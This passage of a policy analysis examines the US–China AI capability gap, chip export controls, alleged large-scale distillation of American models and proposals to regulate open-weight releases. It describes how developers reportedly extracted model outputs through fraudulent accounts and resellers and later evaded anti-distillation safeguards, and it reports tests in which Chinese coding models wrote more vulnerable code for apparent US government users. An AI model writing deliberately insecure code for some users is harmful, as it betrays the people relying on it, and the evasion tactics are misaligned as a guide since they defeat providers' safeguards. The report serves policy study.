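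For four years these rules did little to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route, effective three days later. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a company headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, with exceptions for American companies.

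An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. At an average of 30 per cent of that speed, 750 H100s would need about ten months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and about 70 years to train one like Grok 4. The limit applies to a single site or a group of linked sites, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places, which would be enough for experiments or serving users but not for one very large training run.

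### Keeping up with fewer chips

A rough calculation shows why people expected the shortage to matter more than it has. Suppose the leading company has r times as much computing power as its follower, and both increase theirs by a factor of g each year. Suppose also that the follower has ways to save computing power that the leader doesn't, which let it train an equally good model with s times less. If capability depended only on computing power, the follower would be behind by

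T = 12 × ln(r / s) / ln(g) months.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the table uses g = 4.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | No special savings | Threefold savings | Sixfold savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 20 times | 26 months | 16 months | 10 months |

The measured gap of four to six months is consistent with a tenfold disadvantage in computing power only if followers reduce the computing power they need by a factor of five or six. The formula leaves out improvements in methods, which shorten T by making the frontier advance faster than its chips alone would allow, so Chinese developers may need smaller savings.

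In his Epoch article on keeping up, Anson Ho looks for savings that help the follower more than the leader. It's unclear whether better algorithms do. DeepSeek has published several important ones, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits open publication in China with helping developers there work close to the frontier despite their lack of chips. But researchers need many chips to test whether an idea works at scale, and the companies with the most chips can also pay researchers the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

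Copying other people's methods is quicker than inventing them. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although it had little public information to work from. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But American developers can copy methods too, and they read DeepSeek's papers. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

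Chinese chips help a little. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that an American researcher had told the Financial Times it was only "a matter of time" before Chinese chipmakers caught up. For now, Epoch's projection suggests that Huawei is falling further behind.

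### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is the one method that clearly favours the follower. The leader has already paid for the stronger model, and when a rival buys that model's answers, the leader's chips generate them.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

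| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published totals and examples but not the underlying logs. It also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argued that much of China's progress came from American models, so people were wrong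 to take that progress as evidence that the controls had failed. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, so it is unlikely that Anthropic simply misread its own traffic.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's design. Others have argued mainly about whether anyone did wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where to draw the line between theft and standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. American developers could also be accused of hypocrisy, because they trained on internet text without asking its authors.

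In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. On 30 September OpenAI said it had traced much of another campaign to people linked to Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that this activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the peak activity can't have contributed to that version, though it could have helped with a later model.

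### How much does it contribute?

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements found that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. The review does not establish how much the developers benefit, and nobody outside the companies can measure that directly.

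Ho's best guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power. Part of his evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. Because its developers also improved other things, he treats sixfold savings from distillation as an upper limit. Savings measured on a single benchmark can be far greater, which is a reason to distrust such estimates.

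Anthropic's accusations involve enough data to matter for two of the three companies. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. Unless DeepSeek obtained much more elsewhere, this data can't explain why DeepSeek's models are so good.

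Distillation also has limits. Qwen models that learned from R1 did worse the smaller they were. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Developers still need reinforcement learning to make a model reliable at long tasks. A company can distil only models it has access to, and American developers can restrict their strongest models to selected customers.

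### How earlier forecasts turned out

Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, has testified that the lack of advanced chips is the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States. That claim has held up so far. Epoch AI found that every model that has led its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

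But the shortage did not widen the gap, even though American companies were buying many more chips. Epoch's two averages for open models, 3.5 months and then four, show no clear change. According to 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised in mid-2026 that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their advantage in computing power. He suspects that scores understate the difference, because closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores.

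| Date | Forecaster | Forecast and reason | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Tang Jie, founder of Z.AI | The gap may already be widening | No clear sign of it in Epoch's figures to May |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, Alibaba | At most a 20% chance that a Chinese company overtakes OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years, since too few chips are left for research | Too early to judge |
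| April 2026 | Anson Ho, Epoch AI | The gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and slow Chinese chip production | Correct so far |
| Mid-2026 | Nathan Lambert | Open developers will keep pace on established benchmarks, but Chinese ones may run short of money from late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later | Correct through the summer; the rest is too early to judge |
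| October 2026 | Robert Lea, Bloomberg Intelligence | The American lead may not last, because Chinese models have nearly caught up | The lead grew in November on another index |

Lea's forecast shows how much estimates of the gap depend on the choice of test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that he put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 earlier in the year. He compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. A month and a half later, the Artificial Analysis index showed a much wider gap.

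Ho also described how the gap could grow even if the difference in chips stays the same, because the leading companies can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. He thought this effect was barely noticeable in April but expected it to become important within a few years. Lambert adds that products such as Claude Code give closed developers a stream of real tasks and feedback to train on, which open developers can't easily collect.

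### The reports of autumn 2026

In late November Reuters reported that Z.AI had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month. The article, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the model, which has about 3 trillion weights, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has usually released a major model every six months and expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One person familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

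Moonshot is more exposed than most because it rents chips for training and prefers foreign providers. It has scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The chips that Chinese developers rent abroad make up about 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. By the formula above, losing them all would set an average company back about four months, and Moonshot longer. But the rule gives existing providers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences, so it can't yet have cut off all of these chips.

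The action against distillation had more time to work. In October, Anthropic said that its new safeguards had reduced the data lost to suspected distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. The Korean broadcaster SBS, summarising an article in The Information, reports that Chinese developers who send an American model a suspicious question may get a shallower answer or have the question passed to a weaker model. Chinese companies now try other methods, such as asking the American model to criticise their own model's answers. Moonshot has also turned to models from Google and Meta, so a block by two companies doesn't end the practice.

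The nine-month figure comes from the same article. One source said that people at DeepSeek had estimated that the gap, then three to six months, could grow to nine if American developers blocked distillation entirely. This is a second-hand account of a private estimate, and no one has met its condition. Several news sites repeated the number without the condition. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* applied it to distillation and chip limits together, although the reported estimate covered only distillation. If both measures worked fully, the gap could exceed nine months.

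Western publishers of open models could limit how much the gap widens, because they can buy chips that Chinese companies can't. They were only three or four months behind their Chinese rivals in October, so if those rivals slowed down for a year, a Western publisher that kept releasing weights would probably overtake them within that year.

### A lasting gap or a pause between releases?

The gap in months always grows until the next open model comes out, so late November was a poor time to judge it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes again. Fable 5.2 could start another such cycle.

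Measuring the gap only on days when a new open model sets a record avoids much of this problem. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 arrive late but are each about four to six months behind the closed frontier when released, Chinese developers will have slowed down without losing their ability to catch up. If each record-setting model is further behind than the last, the gap is growing for a more lasting reason.

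Measuring the gap against a fixed target would also help. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If an open model matches it by early March 2027, the gap is no more than six months. If none has matched it by early June, the gap is more than nine. The comparison needs to use the same version of the same test throughout, because October's change to the Artificial Analysis index moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from ahead of Astra to behind it.

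Two other observations would help identify the cause. If Chinese models keep pace through the spring even though American developers are blocking most distillation, then distillation contributed less than Anthropic claims. That test is cleaner for companies that haven't switched to distilling Google's or Meta's models. Z.AI also says a new design lets its 750-billion-weight GLM-5.4, released in late November, match models with two to three trillion weights. If independent tests confirm that, Chinese developers can use better algorithms to make up for some of the missing chips, at least until American companies adopt the same design.

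## Could rules that bind every developer make a delay effective?

Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train, but not what they publish. Rules on release could make other developers wait too. One developer's delay is useful only until a rival publishes an equal model, so a rule helps a cautious developer only if it lengthens the time until that happens, g. If a Chinese company is five months from publishing an equal model, a law that makes every American developer wait a year leaves g at five months. If the Chinese company has to wait a year too, g rises to twelve months, provided that no developer elsewhere publishes sooner.

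Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are already on private disks around the world, and no rule can retrieve them. Even an agreement that bound every developer could therefore only hold back abilities that exceed those of these two models.

### The rules in early December 2026

No American statute governed when a developer could publish weights. In June President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary. On 4 August officials told American companies in a closed meeting that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp,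 Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described a broader exemption for cheaper open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not check how far the exemption goes.

The exemption slightly weakens closed developers' position. If a closed model waits 30 days for review and open models don't, the closed developer's public lead shrinks by up to a month.

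| Measure | Status | What it would mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, finalised in August | Reportedly exempt |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress on 1 September | Promotes American open models and publicises the risks of Chinese ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Shutdown orders for some costly, high-earning systems |
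| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with changes proposed | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | No open-source exemption for models with systemic risk |

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would not require any developer to delay releasing model weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as a bill to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls that a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*.

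The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a newly published open model, which would have no revenue from the previous year. Even if it did, an order could reach the companies hosting the model but not people running their own copies.

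The FRONTIER Act would make state rules on safety plans and incident reporting federal. Some supporters of open models suspect it is a way to shut those models down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that no law can both let everyone publish any open model, whatever the government finds, and deal with catastrophic misuse. He is right, but a law that binds only one country's developers may not deal with that misuse either.

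Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Democrats don't have enough seats to override a veto on their own.

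European law goes further. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used just over half that amount, while the largest Chinese open model that ChinaTalk found had used about twice as much. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks if they offer the model in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act still lets them publish the weights and sets no waiting period.

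### An American ceiling on open models

In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the US government would go much further and, within six months, ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He chose that timeframe because he expected an open model to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos by then and alarm officials.

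Five weeks before his deadline, the government had not done so. Moonshot and Z.AI had published several models stronger than GLM-5.2, and American officials had blocked none of them. But Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported in late August that the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models.

Lambert opposed the ban he predicted, arguing that if China did not impose the same limit, a bad actor could easily get the forbidden model anyway. His argument is supported by the fact that Western open models trail the best Chinese ones, so a limit on American publishers would restrain the companies least likely to publish first. The government could also order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove Chinese models above the ceiling. That would deter casual users, but others could go to a Chinese site such as ModelScope.

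A ceiling would do more to restrain OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose closed models are well ahead of any open one. If one of them published its best weights, it would release abilities that people could not get elsewhere. They have shown no sign of wanting to, so the rule would mainly guard against a change in their policies. It would do more harm if officials were slow to raise the ceiling as technology improved. Lambert expects this delay because he thinks closed developers lobby more effectively.

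Companies that would have to obey such a rule have lobbied too. A representative of Reflection AI, which had not yet published a model, asked officials in June to exempt some open models depending on their capabilities, according to a report that Lambert quotes.

### A ban on American firms using Chinese weights

The US government has considered several ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. PPC Land, summarising an Axios report, lists trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories and an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. By July, officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all of these plans. In November the administration was discussing a milder rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose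 Chinese AI use*.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican House committee chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's models. The government could enforce the proposed ban through its contracts. Enforcing a ban across the economy would be much harder, because a downloaded model can run without contacting its developer and, according to the chairmen's report, it is difficult to track how widely companies use Chinese models.

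Such a ban might protect the organisations that obey it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Booz Allen is a large government contractor, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

The ban would do little to stop misuse. Amodei pointed out in July that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. For a developer deciding when to publish, the main effect would be that it could hold back its weights for longer without losing American customers to Qwen or Kimi. The delay would be no more useful to the public, because criminals could still download both.

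Many companies would object to rules that delay open releases, because they rely on open-weight models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

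### What the Fable 5 order removed

A 2026 government order gives some idea of how much restricting one supplier achieves. The order came on 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, and led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web calls it the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as evidence that people could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent. According to *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, GLM-5.2 then overtook Anthropic's models on OpenRouter at a sixth of the price. About 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos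 by around the start of July, but Fable 5 was still unavailable.

GLM-5.2 scored nine points lower than Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index that month, so the order did keep some ability away from users for several weeks. But if GPT-5.5 already had the particular ability that worried officials, as Anthropic said, the order inconvenienced Anthropic's customers and protected very little. The government published neither its evidence nor a standard, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was right.

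The government could switch off Fable 5 only because every copy was on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, an order three days later would have been useless. The case therefore mainly supports holding back models with abilities that nobody else offers.

### Testing every capable model

Anthropic has proposed a rule that would also apply to its rivals. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei rejected a ban on open weights and asked for mandatory pre-release tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also asked for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

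The right time to test a model is before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If a model is found to be good at designing attacks, a closed developer can add filters and monitoring and then sell access, but an open developer has to weaken the model itself or withhold the weights. A test that applies equally to both would therefore delay some open models indefinitely. Amodei says that testing should show whether developers can reduce the risk, and points to research on training methods that might make open models safer.

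Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Otherwise they would have the same weakness as an American ceiling. Global tests could lengthen g, which neither a ban on American use nor the White House framework would do.

Anthropic would also benefit commercially. AI Central's *Cui Bono* notes that all three of Amodei's proposals match the company's business interests. Lambert calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture, an attempt to use government rules against competitors. But testing would also impose costs on Anthropic and give more power to a government that had just switched off the company's best model.

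The companies on the other side also have interests. Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both signed the July industry letter, were building custom open-weight models together for government agencies, while Palantir's chief executive attacked the prices of closed models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

### Antitrust relief in exchange for releases

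American developers might try to agree among themselves to hold back weights, but competition law is an obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, considers agreements to slow AI development, which Amodei called for in September. It warns that courts could treat them as deals between competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover them only partly. An agreement on a common release lag would probably raise the same problem, so companies would need support from Congress or a regulator.

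Leading developers want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed granting it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation (Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, *New Policy Memo*).

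The proposal covers only companies that want the relief, and the obvious penalty for missing a release is losing it. Its only effect on Chinese weights already in use would be to offer builders something better. It also aims to shorten delays. For a developer still holding back its weights, a scheduled release by a leading American company could easily be the next equal model from someone else, which would shorten g.

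The three think there is a narrow range in which a model is strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not a threat to its developer's business. On Epoch's 2026 figures, a leading developer has about six months before open rivals catch up, so the evaluation and any repairs would have to fit within that time. A failed independent evaluation would also have to be able to stop a release, or the schedule would pressure companies to publish anyway.

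In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) likewise wants the US government to make safer American open models a national priority. This might improve the models that ordinary companies use, but an attacker could still choose a Chinese one.

### Agreement with China

China matters most, and its government has started talking to Washington about AI. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and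 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced anything about model weights. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has been promoting open-source AI to developing countries, so a limit on open release would be awkward for him as well.

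Developers would need a shared test before they could be held to a shared threshold. In October, estimates by Epoch and the US standards institute of how far open models trailed on cyber skills differed by two or three months, and developers' own scores are even harder to compare. The two governments would have to agree on the tasks, the token budget and who runs the model. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so this kind of access is possible.

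Each government would then need the power to stop a release. China may soon have it, if officials adopt the draft export licences for large models. The United States has no comparable law for weights. Breaches would be easy to detect because publishing a model is public, whereas a company can train one in secret. But published weights cannot be recovered, so the agreement would depend on checks before release and on penalties strong enough to deter companies. France and the United Arab Emirates would have to join, since developers there also publish weights.

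A delay that bound every developer would hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, because open weights help them win foreign customers, while the American companies already sell closed access. China would probably want something in return, most obviously advanced chips. Amodei wants to deny China those chips but also needs its cooperation on testing, and these aims may conflict.

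A limit on biology alone might be easier to agree on. Amodei thinks China would cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because they endanger China too. Few paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so developers would lose little by leaving that ability out or delaying release. They would lose more by holding back cyber skills, which overlap with ordinary programming.

American fear of falling behind China is another obstacle to any agreement. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. That is a serious problem for limits on training, but it should matter less for limits on releasing weights. If both countries held back weights for a year after any company first offered a model at a given level of capability, American companies could keep developing and selling closed models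 at full speed. Defenders would get twelve months instead of the four to seven that AISI measured for cyber skills.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
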